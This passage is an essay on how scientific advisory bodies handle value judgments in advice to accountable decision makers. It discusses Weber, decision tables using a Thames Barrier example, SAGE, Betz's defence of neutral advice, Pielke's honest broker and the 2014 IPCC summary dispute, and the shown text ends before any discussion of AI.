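# How expert advisory bodies should present advice and its value assumptions to accountable decision makers, with application to advanced AI

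## What advisory bodies do and where value judgments enter

Scientific advice to government gives officials expert judgments on questions they cannot settle themselves, such as whether a vaccine works or how far the sea will rise. Much of it comes from advisory bodies, which are groups of experts inside or attached to a government or international organisation. An advisory body gives its judgments to an accountable decision maker and does not itself decide. An accountable decision maker is an elected official, or an official appointed under elected authority, who must answer publicly for the decision.

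Advice that recommends something combines a professional basis with a value premise. The professional basis rests on evidence, methods and expert estimates. The value premise is a judgment about what matters, or how much, and the recommendation does not follow from the professional basis without it. For example, an estimate of how high a flood a barrier will hold back belongs to the professional basis, but the recommendation that the government build the barrier also requires a judgment that protecting the houses behind it is worth the money.

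### Who advises whom

A standing committee is permanent and covers one subject or one department. Under the UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), a department or public body funds the committee and receives its advice, normally through the chair. Members serve as individuals with a duty to the public interest, not as representatives of their employers. In Germany, advisory boards within individual ministries have considerable freedom to choose their own topics, according to *Recourse to Scientific Knowledge*, part of SGI's project comparing how governments work.

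The United States has relied on such committees more heavily than most countries. Scientific American put their number at roughly 1,000, costing $400 million a year. A 1972 law requires balanced advice, disclosure of financial conflicts and openness to the public. The number of committees is falling. The health department ended 77 of its committees in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, after ending more than ten in a year only once since 1997. A White House spokesman replied that the committees had done little to inform policy during the pandemic. Across the government, the second Trump administration has ended more than 100 science-focused committees, according to a count by the journal *Nature* cited in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026).

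A chief scientific adviser is one person with direct access to a minister or president. Reillon (2015) notes in *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the European Union* that no individual can match a committee's depth. The adviser's strength is explaining other scientists' knowledge directly to the decision maker, often informally. In-house technical institutes employ their own researchers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, for example, began in 1957 as a nuclear research centre and by 2015 had 3,000 staff working on energy, health, security and other subjects. International assessment panels write for many governments at once. The best known, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), dates from 1988 and assesses published climate research. Some newer panels on advanced AI have borrowed from its design.

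Who gets to read the advice matters more for value judgments than the legal form of the body that gives it. Anne Glover advised the President of the European Commission from 2012 to 2014, largely in confidence, which left her influence on policy unclear, as Scientific American reported. Nine health and environment groups asked the incoming president to scrap the post, calling it "unaccountable, untransparent and controversial". In an interview with Paquay (2015), *I strongly support NGOs' call for more transparency*, Glover rejected the charge of undue influence but agreed that the role should be more transparent. She would have preferred to publish her formal advice, with the facts she had considered and the names of the people she had spoken to. She thought some conversations had to stay private, though, because outsiders would misread a president's questions. The Commission now has a group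 of seven advisers, whose interests appear in a public register, according to the European Commission's *About the advisors*. British committees normally publish advice when they give it or soon afterwards, and record their reasons if they do not.

A private adviser can ask a minister what she cares about and fit the advice to her answer. Pamuk (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, points out that advising would be straightforward if it always involved one adviser and one decision maker who could state her goals and her attitude to risk. But when advice is private, nobody else can check what the two of them assumed. A body that publishes for everyone has readers who want different things, and some will search the report for material to use in arguments. According to the OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making*, disputes that scientists once kept among themselves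 have become public, and interested parties use them to support positions they already hold.

### Facts for experts, ends for politicians

Under the usual division of labour, experts supply the facts and politicians choose the ends. *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos 2023) quotes two sayings to this effect, both perhaps apocryphal: Margaret Thatcher's "advisors advise, ministers decide" and Winston Churchill's remark that experts should be on tap but not on top. The main reason for this division is democratic. Voters chose the minister, or chose the people who appointed her, but they did not choose the hydrologist who advises her, so the hydrologist's opinion of what matters should carry no special weight in policy.

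The idea goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In 1904 Weber and his fellow editors had to explain how a journal that called itself strictly scientific could also criticise legislation. Weber answered in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* that science can do a great deal to help a person decide. It can establish whether the means suit the end, how likely they are to work, what side effects they will have, and what else the person values that they would have to give up. It can also identify the standards behind a wish and test whether they are consistent. The choice itself is up to the person who acts. Weber wrote that "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do", only what he can do and, sometimes, what he really wants.

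In his later lecture *Science as Vocation*, Weber put the same thought in conditional form: if you take this stand, you must use these means and accept these consequences. He also warned that sticking to facts does not guarantee neutrality. He told the students that letting "the facts speak for themselves" is the most unfair way for a teacher to put across a political position.

Weber's view was subtler than the slogan it is remembered by. He conceded that scholars' personal values had often influenced their arguments without acknowledgment, even their claims about cause and effect. He denied that a compromise between parties is any more scientific than the extremes, so on his view a committee does not make its advice neutral by splitting the difference. He also thought that purely technical questions are rarer than they look. Factory inspection, for example, seems to raise only questions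 of means as long as everyone takes its goal as self-evident. Hammersley (2017) argues that social scientists who reject Weber's value neutrality, as most now do, have largely misunderstood it, and these passages support his argument.

Weber, however, was writing about scholars, and he urged restraint in the lecture room partly because students had to sit there and could not answer back. A minister can answer back, but she often cannot tell which parts of the advice are open to her disagreement. The division of labour has nonetheless become official doctrine in many places. Pamuk finds it in the stated missions of both the IPCC and the US National Academies of Sciences.

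### The decision table

Roussos breaks a decision into parts with a decision table, a basic tool of decision theory, which helps show where facts stop and ends begin. Each row is an option the decision maker could take. Each column is a state of the world, meaning the circumstances that will affect the result. Each cell holds the consequence of taking that option in that state.

The example is a replacement for the Thames Barrier, the set of movable gates that protects London from flooding. The figures are simplified and do not describe the real barrier. The official in charge wants London to be safe, which here means protected against a hundred-year flood, one with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year. In the example, the present barrier meets that standard until the sea has risen by 30 cm. Scientists estimate how far the sea will rise, usually as a range with a level of confidence,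 such as a 66% chance of a rise between 70 and 90 cm. Engineers offer one design that copes with a rise of up to 70 cm and a more expensive one that copes with more. With these two designs available, the official no longer needs the separate column for rises above 90 cm that was in an earlier draft of the table. The finished table is below.

| | Sea rises less than 30 cm | Sea rises 30 to 70 cm | Sea rises more than 70 cm |
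|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Present barrier sufficient | Damaging floods | Catastrophic floods |
| Build the lower barrier | Sufficient but unnecessary | Sufficient and cost-effective | Money wasted, damaging floods |
| Build the higher barrier | Sufficient but unnecessary | Sufficient but excessive | Sufficient and necessary |

Two sets of numbers turn the table into a recommendation. Every state gets a probability. Every consequence gets a utility, a number for how good or bad it is in the decision maker's eyes. The value of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

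V(option) = Pr(state 1) × U(consequence in state 1) + … + Pr(state n) × U(consequence in state n)

Orthodox decision theory recommends the option with the highest value.

Some invented numbers illustrate the roles of the two sets. Suppose the three states have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and losses are counted in points: 10 for the cost of the lower barrier, 20 for the cost of the higher one, 40 for damaging floods and 100 for catastrophic ones. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 50 points. The lower barrier has an expected loss of 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 and the higher barrier 20, so the higher barrier is recommended. If the official instead counts damaging floods as 30 points, the lower barrier's expected loss falls to 19 and it becomes the recommendation, even though the scientists' estimates are unchanged. The probabilities, the performance of each design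 and the building costs in pounds are the professional basis, while the weight given to flood damage relative to public money is a value premise.

Policy analysts seldom draw up such a table, as Roussos admits, but it is useful for showing who contributes what to a decision. In practice, scientists help shape every part of it, although on the simple picture experts fill in the columns and the probabilities while politicians fill in the utilities.

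### Where value judgments enter

Value judgments enter as soon as someone decides what the problem is. Roussos imagines water scientists who warn a government of the flood risk to a village. One remedy is to let the water into a diversion area, open land away from the houses. If the scientists have framed the problem as harm to people and property in the village, they may never consider the crops and livestock in the diversion area.

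An advisory body can choose the wrong options to consider without anyone noticing. In February 2020 SAGE, the committee that advises the British government in emergencies, discussed restricting travel and movement in response to the new coronavirus. According to the minutes, its members called such measures "draconian". They left them out of early consideration, partly because they predicted that the public would not put up with them, but by late March the country was in lockdown. The prediction was an empirical claim, though hardly one on which epidemiologists are the authorities. Roussos suspects that it had fused with a feeling about how a free country ought to behave, so that the members mistook a moral objection for a practical one.

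SAGE also illustrates how a committee can leave consequences out of the cells. Almost all its members were epidemiologists, doctors or biomedical scientists, and at first its advice dealt only with physical harm from the disease. Closing schools also deprives children of some of their education, perhaps with effects that last for years. A committee can easily overlook a harm that none of its members study, and that harm then gets no weight.

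Even on factual questions, advisers make value judgments when they turn probabilities into definite answers. Officials often want such answers, for example on whether masks reduce transmission. To give one, advisers need an evidential threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before they treat a claim as established. Any threshold brings inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. The two errors usually hurt different people, so where to set the threshold depends on which error seems worse. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid this judgment.

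Pamuk describes a case from 1976, when swine flu broke out among army recruits in New Jersey and killed one soldier. A federal advisory committee recommended making a vaccine but not yet giving it to anyone. The director of the Centers for Disease Control wanted to go further, so he polled the members by telephone, and they agreed, or at least acquiesced. Forty million Americans got the vaccine, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. Errors toward reassurance can do more harm. Before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, Italy's Major Risk Committee concluded that a big earthquake was unlikely, and 309 people died. The harm fell on different people in the two cases, but neither outcome proves that the experts misread the evidence, since unlikely things do happen.

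Value judgments also enter through vocabulary. Philosophers call words such as "harm", "damage" and "safe" "thick concepts" because they describe and evaluate at once. An adviser who says that a disease has spread through a forest reports a change, calls it bad and implies that somebody should treat it. Advisers could avoid such words, but Pamuk doubts that this would be useful, because a minister given only a list of chemical changes in a lake after acid rain would not know whether to worry. In the barrier example, London counted as "safe" if the yearly chance of a worse flood was 1%. Someone had to decide that 1% was tolerable and 2% was not, and no measurement of the Thames could have settled that.

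Simplifying involves the same sort of choices. Officials who tell the public that a vaccine is safe leave out a tiny risk of a severe reaction because it is negligible for most purposes. Pamuk suggests that some parents who refuse vaccination understand the science well enough but give that risk enormous weight. Their refusal may still be wrong, since it exposes other people's children to disease. But the officials left out the fact these parents cared about most, and a parent who later discovers the omission has a reason to distrust them.

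People expect to find value judgments in the weighing of outcomes, but they often overlook one of them, the attitude to uncertainty. In the earlier invented example, with damaging floods counted as a loss of 30 points, the lower barrier has an average loss of 19 points and the higher barrier 20. But the lower barrier also carries a 30% chance of losing 40 points, while the higher barrier never loses more than 20. An official who dislikes taking risks with London might gladly accept the slightly worse average. Roussos calls such dispositions uncertainty attitudes and classes them as values, because two people can agree on every probability and still differ in them. Ethicists have not settled which attitude is right for someone who decides on behalf of a whole population, and advisers who report only the averages in effect make that choice for the official.

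Under a UK Government rule, a committee that offers a range of options should separate those that reflect different interpretations of the evidence, or uncertainty in it, from those that depend on social, ethical or economic considerations. This is sensible for the value judgments that advisers notice, but the SAGE minutes give reason to think that they do not notice them all.

### Values, interests and bias

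People who complain that an adviser's values have influenced a report often mean interests or bias. Liora Salter, whose 1988 study of regulatory standards Roussos draws on, used "values" roughly for moral considerations and "interests" for the stakes of particular groups, such as the company that makes a chemical or the workers who handle it. Scientists can properly report what a finding means for the workers. Salter reserved "bias" for misconduct, such as being in somebody's pay, falsifying data or deliberately leaving out an awkward fact. The philosopher Philip Kitcher similarly distinguishes judging that data are good enough, given what is at stake for human welfare, from accepting a conclusion because it will make you money, which nobody defends.

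Advisory bodies have a standard procedure for handling financial interests. Members of British committees must declare anything that the public might reasonably think could influence them, the secretariat publishes the declarations, and members with a conflict withdraw from the discussion. This procedure does not work for value judgments, because every member has to rely on them. A hydrologist who owns no shares in a construction firm must still decide how bad a flooded street is, or adopt someone else's view, and if every member with such a view withdrew, none would remain. Readers therefore cannot learn what value judgments the advice rests on from a register of interests, even one that shows no conflicts.

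Pamuk observes that scholars now widely accept that advice cannot be entirely free of values, but they disagree about what advisers should do as a result. Advisers could avoid moral and political judgment as far as they can and recommend nothing, or they could set out several policies with their consequences and leave the choice open. They could also recommend one policy and state the value premises behind it, or publish their disagreements and let outsiders join the argument. Much depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer: whether a committee can separate its evidence from its values in practice, whether people trust an adviser less for stating values openly, and whether a minister who accepts a ready-made recommendation is still meaningfully accountable for it.

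## The case for neutral advice without recommendations

In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, Pamuk defines neutral advice as advice whose authors refrain from judgments about moral and political values, although she goes on to criticise the ideal. She treats neutrality as a matter of degree, so its defenders need not believe that any committee achieves it fully, or that science itself is free of values. Like Weber, she does not regard a compromise between rival camps as neutral. A neutral committee on the Thames Barrier would report how far the sea may rise and what each design would withstand and cost, but would not say which one to build.

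### The argument from democracy

Roussos finds one defence of this ideal running through political theorists' work on technocracy, meaning rule by experts. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. In a democracy, policy should follow values that citizens have chosen, usually by choosing the people who represent them.
2. Citizens did not elect the advisers, whose values are unlikely to match theirs.
3. If advisers build their own values into the advice, those values will steer the policy, even when a minister makes the formal decision.
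4. Advisers should therefore keep their values out of the advice.

Most people who accept representative government would accept the opening premise. To support the claim that scientists' values differ from the public's, Pamuk notes that scientists are highly educated, disproportionately male and white, and mostly from well-off families. But even a committee that perfectly mirrored the population would have no mandate from it.

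The US vaccine committee's advice on COVID-19 in 2020 shows how advisers' values can steer policy. The committee, which had also advised on swine flu in 1976, had to say who should get the scarce vaccines first. After healthcare workers, it proposed to put all essential workers ahead of older people. Essential workers included more members of minorities, whose communities the disease had hit hardest, while older Americans were mostly white. The committee knew that its plan would mean more deaths overall but called the difference "minimal". Critics pointed out that the difference was thousands of lives, according to the government's own data. The committee then moved people over 75 up the list. Its first plan may have reflected a defensible view of justice, but nobody had elected its members to choose one for the country.

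The philosopher Heather Douglas suggests that advisers could use the public's values instead of their own. Pamuk objects that this assumes scientists can work out by reflection what the public values, when citizens normally settle those questions by arguing, campaigning and compromising. This objection supports the case for neutral advice, because an adviser who guesses at the public's values is still choosing which values to use.

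*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) extends the argument to private life. People rely on scientific findings when they decide what to eat or whether to take a drug, and they would lose some control over those decisions if the findings contained someone else's moral assumptions.

The last step of this argument is weak because a minister can reject a value premise that her advisers have stated openly, even though she cannot correct for one she does not know about. The argument therefore rules out hidden value premises, but it rules out stated ones only if ministers tend to accept them anyway.

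### The argument from trust

The American sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois defended neutrality on other grounds, beginning with an 1898 essay on how to study the condition of Black Americans. Bright (2017) reconstructs his reasoning in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*. Du Bois held that the "mediate" aim of science, the reason a society pays for it, is to give democracies information that can guide reform. The "immediate" aim, which scientists should pursue while working, should be truth alone, because scientists who pursue reform directly will achieve neither truth nor reform.

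Both aims depend on public trust. Researchers need the public's permission to do their work, and in a democracy governments can act on the results only if voters believe them. Du Bois thought people withhold this permission and belief from researchers they suspect of having a cause. He expected Southerners, Black and white, to assume that any study of race concealed "some scheme of race amalgamation, political jobbery, or deportation to Africa". His remedy was for scientists to have no such scheme and to make this known.

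For Du Bois, this meant applying the same standard of evidence to every claim, whatever would follow from asserting it. He accused white historians of falsifying the Civil War and its aftermath for the sake of national harmony, but he also faulted those on his own side, the Black historians who answered them, for wanting to prove a case. He saw no point in scientists secretly tailoring their results while posing as neutral, because he expected the truth to come out and destroy the trust they were trying to protect.

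Bright finds a further argument in Du Bois's writings on democracy. Du Bois defended votes for women by arguing that no man can know women's wants as well as women do. He thought decisions improve as more people bring their experience to them, provided those people are well informed. An adviser who withholds or shades a finding because of its likely effects replaces that experience with one person's. On this view, advisers should pass on every hypothesis the evidence leaves open and let the public judge.

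Bright concedes that later philosophers have given good reasons to doubt Du Bois's belief that scientists with causes do worse science. A group of researchers with varied commitments may find the truth faster than a group who seek only the truth, because its members notice what the others miss. *Values Bias and Replicability* defends a position closer to Du Bois's. It argues that scientists with different values choose different methods, which leads to inconsistent results and contributes to the replication crisis, in which many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the work.

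The premise about trust is weaker. Bright admits that Du Bois never properly justified it, and experiments would have to settle whether it is true. Many people who work on assessments still believe it. The political scientist Pielke, in *To assess or to advocate*, warns that the IPCC is drifting into climate advocacy and putting public confidence in its work at risk. Pamuk cites interviews with hundreds of scientists who had taken part in environmental assessments, most of whom thought it possible and necessary to inform policy while staying neutral. But the same research found that the pursuit of neutrality had kept out some of the most competent scientists, because organisers excluded those who had voiced political views in public.

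### How to weaken a claim

The case for neutral advice fails if such advice is impossible, as Rudner's argument about evidential thresholds suggests. Betz grants that the argument works if advisers must give plain answers, such as "dioxins cause cancer", but he denies that they must. In his view, they can instead report the uncertainty and weaken the claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. His benchmark is facts that officials already take for granted, such as that coal burns or plutonium is toxic. These facts could in principle be wrong, but nobody weighs the consequences of error before relying on them.

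Dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, are one of Douglas's examples, and Betz uses them to answer her. Suppose that a committee has to say whether they cause cancer at the low doses most people receive, and that its best data come from much higher doses. On one model there is a safe dose, below which dioxins do nothing. On another, the harm shrinks in proportion to the dose but never reaches zero. The committee's first draft (the sentences and figures here are invented) might be:

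> Dioxins at today's levels do not cause cancer.

To write this, the committee has to pick the safe-dose model and decide that the evidence for it is good enough. If it is wrong, people will go on being poisoned. The opposite mistake would shut down useful businesses. So the committee tries a range:

> Dioxins at today's levels cause between 0 and 40 cancers a year.

This no longer depends on one model, but it still asserts that the true figure lies inside the range. The next draft puts the assumptions into the sentence:

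> If the safe-dose model is right, dioxins at today's levels cause no cancers. If the proportional model is right, they cause about 40 a year. The data do not show which model is right.

If the committee also doubts the figure of 40, it can retreat once more:

> From what we know, dioxins at today's levels may cause no cancers, or they may cause 40 a year. We cannot rule out more.

An official who worries about cancer can regulate based on that last version, and one who worries about jobs can decide not to. Neither has to accept the committee's opinion about which mistake would be worse. Betz similarly imagines a "frank scientist" telling ministers that scientists should not arbitrarily reduce the uncertainty and that elected decision makers should decide how much risk to accept.

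Betz illustrates the method with the IPCC's guidance to its authors on uncertainty, which matches six levels of understanding to kinds of statement. When scientists barely understand a process, they should say so. As understanding improves, they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, a range, a probability and finally a full probability distribution. Betz takes the guidance to mean that experts who cannot agree on a range should give an order of magnitude instead. Critics deny that hedging removes the value judgments. A published response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that hedging fails to do so even in the IPCC's case.

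Betz argues only that neutral advice is possible. The reasons for wanting it have to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the argument about democracy. He also accepts that real committees may lack the time or money to track down every uncertainty, so he treats neutrality as an ideal to approach. Bright reads Du Bois in a similar way and remarks that any virtue could be criticized as unattainable.

### Institutions built on neutrality

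The IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". Under its governing principles, IPCC reports "should be neutral with respect to policy" but may have to deal objectively with factors that bear on particular policies. The panel's job still includes assessing options for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. According to *Policy directed by science*, an article on the site of Brazil's climate change panel (PBMC), the IPCC may lay out the options but never tells governments what to do.

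American regulators of toxic chemicals needed something more definite, because they had to decide about individual substances. By the early 1980s their rulings on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde had caused bitter disputes, and Congress called for a study of whether to separate the scientific work from the regulating. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), defined risk assessment as using the facts to establish how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. It defined risk management as choosing what to do about the hazard, based on the risk assessment and on engineering, economic, social and political considerations.

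The committee recommended only "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two and advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation, although people often remember the study for separating them. It had compared several agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure. It also expected a separate body to respond more slowly to what regulators needed. The committee thought the underlying problem was limited data, which no reorganisation would fix.

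The committee also acknowledged that policy may enter into risk assessment itself, as when an assessor has to choose a model for extrapolating from high doses to low ones. It called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader decisions about regulation. It proposed that a new independent board draft uniform inference guidelines and that the federal agencies adopt them. Such guidelines state in advance which method assessors will use when data are insufficient. As the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) explains, this takes the choice away from individual assessors, and from managers who might want to regulate a particular substance or leave it alone. The National Research Council's *Sustainability and the U.S. EPA* (2011) notes that the 1983 committee knew assessors could not choose between the methods on scientific grounds alone, and that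 a 2009 review again called for clear defaults.

For dioxins, Betz would report the results of both models, while a guideline would tell the assessor which one to use. The guideline produces a single usable number. It also contains a value judgment, but the agency adopted that judgment openly, before anyone knew which company it would hurt. Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, accuses scientists and policymakers of keeping up a "façade" by pretending that all thought about consequences belongs to risk management. That is unfair to the 1983 committee, which said the opposite. Hicks also argues, in a criticism that is harder to answer, that reasonable scientists disagree in almost every case, so a claim to be value-free cannot by itself make an agency's conclusions legitimate.

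American intelligence analysts work under a similar rule. It grew out of the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which, according to the National Intelligence University, expressed confidence in its judgments without explaining the basis for that confidence. Congress passed a law in 2004, and in 2007 the intelligence agencies put its requirements into a directive, ICD 203. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), forbids analysts to let a preference for any policy influence their judgments. It requires them to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and to explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. It also defines words for probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80%.

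These assumptions are mostly about the world, for instance that a foreign leader wants to stay in power. An analyst could label every one of them correctly without mentioning a value premise. The directive also differs sharply from Betz on caution, since it tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An analyst who weakened every sentence until it was as safe as "coal burns" would break that rule. ODNI evidently thinks analysts can give a clear estimate that may be wrong without having a preference about policy.

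### Neutrality against usefulness

Pamuk argues that a democracy expects its advisers to be both neutral and useful, and that these expectations conflict. Advisers who judge what matters risk overstepping their role, but if they avoid such judgments, they leave out things the government needs to know. She objects to attempts to choose, summarise and word the evidence on scientific grounds alone. She does not object to the lack of a recommendation, since she thinks advice can be useful without one.

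The most serious omissions are outcomes that are unlikely but grave. A committee that reports only its best-supported findings will leave out a possibility for which the evidence is thin, but an outcome's importance to the decision maker depends on how bad it is as well as how probable. In the earlier invented example, the higher Thames barrier had an expected loss of 20 points, all of it building cost. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the sea rises far enough to overwhelm even that barrier, with a loss of 1,000 points. This adds 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 points and doubles the expected loss. A committee that left the possibility out as too speculative would have hidden half of the expected loss, along with any reason to consider a barrier that engineers could raise later.

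Pamuk makes the same point about models. An official who dislikes risk may do better with a model that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and a less accurate model can be more useful if it covers the decisions the official has to make. Neutrality can also overlook real differences between the people it is supposed to serve. Pamuk cites research on scientific advisers to the European Union who, under pressure not to favour any country, relied on scientific arguments alone and neglected individual countries' social and economic priorities. She adds that governments may ignore advice that does not address their practical concerns. She proposes that committees publish dissenting opinions and open their advice to public argument.

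A defender of neutrality can answer much of this. Betz's method requires advisers to weaken uncertain claims, not delete them. An adviser can still say, "We cannot rule out a rise that would overwhelm either barrier," and the official then hears exactly what Pamuk fears would go unheard. Betz explicitly counts bare possibilities and worst cases as relevant to policy. ODNI likewise requires analysts to assess alternatives when improbable events could have large effects, while keeping its ban on policy preferences.

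Committees can also do harm by hedging too little. Pamuk reports that several advisers who went along with mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976 later admitted they had thought a pandemic unlikely, but that nobody told the policymakers. A neutral statement of the odds would have been more useful to President Ford than the united recommendation he received.

Decision makers can also make neutral advice useful through the questions they ask. Betz thinks values can determine what scientists investigate without breaching neutrality, as long as they do not determine the findings. A minister can therefore tell her committee which outcomes she fears most and ask about each of them, however improbable. Betz also allows advisers to say which policy follows from a given set of moral assumptions, because they are not asserting the assumptions. He agrees that it would count against the ideal if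 neutral advice led to worse decisions, but finds that the critics who claim this offer no detailed evidence.

The reply works less well when time is short. Late in life Du Bois came to regret his insistence on pure truth-seeking. He compared himself to a bridge-builder who has to build before anyone has tested the materials. Bright takes him to mean that in an emergency a scientist may have to back a hypothesis on less evidence than science normally requires. Betz would say that the minister can act on a mere possibility, so her advisers need not pretend to be sure. But in an emergency she may read only one page, and she may not know enough to ask about the danger that matters most. Her advisers then have to decide which remote possibilities are grave enough to put on that page, and this requires a view of what would be grave.

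## The case for mapping options and their consequences

Advisers can do more than report findings without recommending a policy. They can write an option map, a report that sets out several policies with their consequences and trade-offs. An option map for London's flood defences would cover the two barriers on the engineers' list, and perhaps storing floodwater upstream or moving people out of the lowest streets. Supporters of option maps think an official learns more from such a report than from findings alone, because it covers actions she could take. She also keeps more of the choice than she would if her advisers gave her a single proposal.

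### Pielke's four roles

Pielke, the political scientist who warned that the IPCC was drifting into advocacy, made the best-known case for mapping options and their consequences. In *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the opening chapter of his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, a visitor asks a local where to eat. Roussos summarises four ways the local might respond. A pure scientist offers only research on nutrition. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as where to find the nearest vegan restaurant. An issue advocate tries to persuade the visitor to choose one restaurant, or at least a type of food, such as Thai. An honest broker of policy alternatives describes all the relevant restaurants, helps the visitor compare them, and lets the visitor choose.

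Roussos likens the arbiter to a human search engine. The honest broker is more active and tries to find out what the visitor's problem is. Pielke (2006) compares honest brokers to travel websites, which list flights and hotels from many companies, whereas an airline uses its site to promote its own services.

Pielke thinks each role can be appropriate, depending on how much people agree about values and how uncertain the facts are. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* retells his contrast between two extremes. When a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so information about its path largely settles whether to run to the basement. Information does much less to settle a dispute about abortion. An arbiter is enough where people share a goal and have a clear technical question. In an interview with the University of Colorado Boulder (2023),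 Pielke gives the example of committees that advise on approving vaccines. He doubts that pure scientists exist, since a real one would need enormous wealth and isolation from the rest of the world.

Where values conflict and the facts are uncertain, Pielke wants experts to be either open advocates or honest brokers. He concedes in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that honest brokers are unnecessary when advocacy groups together already cover the available choices.

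Pielke objects to stealth issue advocacy, in which experts push a policy while appearing only to report the science. His main example is the reaction to *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners said. Many scientists attacked the book's science as though discrediting it would also discredit the book's politics. But Pielke notes that on forests, Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the science and still agreed about what to do. On climate, they largely agreed about the science but disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. These two cases show that agreement on the facts is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement on action.

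Pielke is less convincing when he extends the charge of stealth advocacy to Rajendra Pachauri, who called for support of the Kyoto Protocol while he chaired the IPCC. Pachauri may have misused his position, but he did not hide his advocacy.

Pielke's remedy is for scientists to engage more with policy. If they stick to the facts, he argues, officials will ask lobbyists what the facts mean for action. Experts can also invent options. Pielke recalls the dispute over CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. While some scientists argued for or against regulation, others developed substitutes, and industry then became more willing to accept the rules, which more evidence about the ozone layer might not have achieved.

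### Why ends and means depend on each other

Pielke's honest broker leaves the goals to the decision maker. The climate economist Ottmar Edenhofer and his colleague Martin Kowarsch think advisers should also help the decision maker examine her goals. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), they reject two common models of advice and try to improve on a third. All three models come from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

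In the technocratic model, researchers determine both the ends and the means, and politicians turn the result into law. Economists might weigh costs against benefits, recommend limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and propose nuclear power and large-scale bioenergy (fuel from crops and wood) to achieve this. Edenhofer and Kowarsch object that politicians often use such advice to claim a scientific consensus for a policy that rests on disputed values.

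The decisionist model is close to the doctrine that experts supply facts and politicians choose ends. Policymakers set the goal, researchers find the means, and policymakers enact them. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think many large environmental assessments work this way and that, as a result, nobody asks researchers whether the goal still makes sense once the downsides of pursuing it are known.

In the pragmatic model, researchers, policymakers and the public settle ends and means together through discussion. Edenhofer and Kowarsch prefer this, but they find most versions vague about what researchers are supposed to contribute. Their own version draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people should judge ideas by their practical consequences. It works as follows:

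1. **Analyse the problem.** Researchers do this with the people it affects. If those people disagree about what the problem is, the researchers explore several versions of it.
2. **Set out alternative pathways.** A pathway joins a goal to the policies for reaching it, so the map contains different goals as well as different routes to the same one.
3. **Trace the consequences.** Researchers follow the direct effects of each pathway, the later effects that may strengthen or cancel them, and the side effects on other things people care about.
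4. **Reconsider the ends.** If even the best means do serious harm elsewhere, people may add a goal, change the weight they give to one, or abandon it.
5. **Look back.** After the public has debated the map and the government has acted, researchers study what actually happened and use it in the next assessment.

The researchers have to agree that each pathway is soundly described, but not on which is best.

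Bioenergy is the main example. Suppose a government taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. On a first analysis, the cheapest energy mix includes a lot of bioenergy. But clearing land for the crops releases greenhouse gases, which undoes some of the benefit, and growing them may push up food prices. Burning less fossil fuel, meanwhile, makes the air cleaner and may make energy supplies more secure. The government now has to consider food, health and energy security as well as temperature and cost, and it may decide that 2°C is the wrong limit.

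In this example, nobody could have fixed the ends first and left the means to the experts, because when the government chose 2°C, it did not know what it was asking people to give up. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that trading food prices against warming still requires a way of weighing people's welfare and a fair democratic procedure, so the side effects alone do not determine a new goal.

A defender of the decisionist model could reply that a minister can name a goal, hear from her advisers what it would do to food prices, and then reconsider it. Weber, too, expected science to tell people when pursuing a goal would mean giving up something else they valued. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. But a committee told to find the cheapest route to 2°C may never examine food prices, and the minister would then lack the information she needs to reconsider her goal.

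### The 2014 dispute over the IPCC summary

Edenhofer had a chance to try the model he developed with Kowarsch as one of three co-chairs of the IPCC's Working Group III, which assesses ways to cut emissions. The two write that it guided the group's work "to some extent". The group's 2014 report compared several temperature goals and the consequences of acting immediately or later, but did not recommend a goal.

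Governments accept an IPCC report as a whole, but they must approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line, and all of them have to agree. In April 2014 delegates from about 195 countries met in Berlin to approve a 33-page summary of more than 2,000 pages. They disagreed over material that grouped countries by income and compared the groups' emissions. According to Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, highly industrialised countries had contributed most to emissions since the industrial revolution and did not like the implication that they should do more. Their emissions had recently begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries were growing fast, and emerging economies feared that this would count against them in negotiations. The delegates could not agree in the short time they had, so they removed the material.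 According to the IPCC's official record (2014), 13 delegations, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and Venezuela, entered reservations about grouping countries by income.

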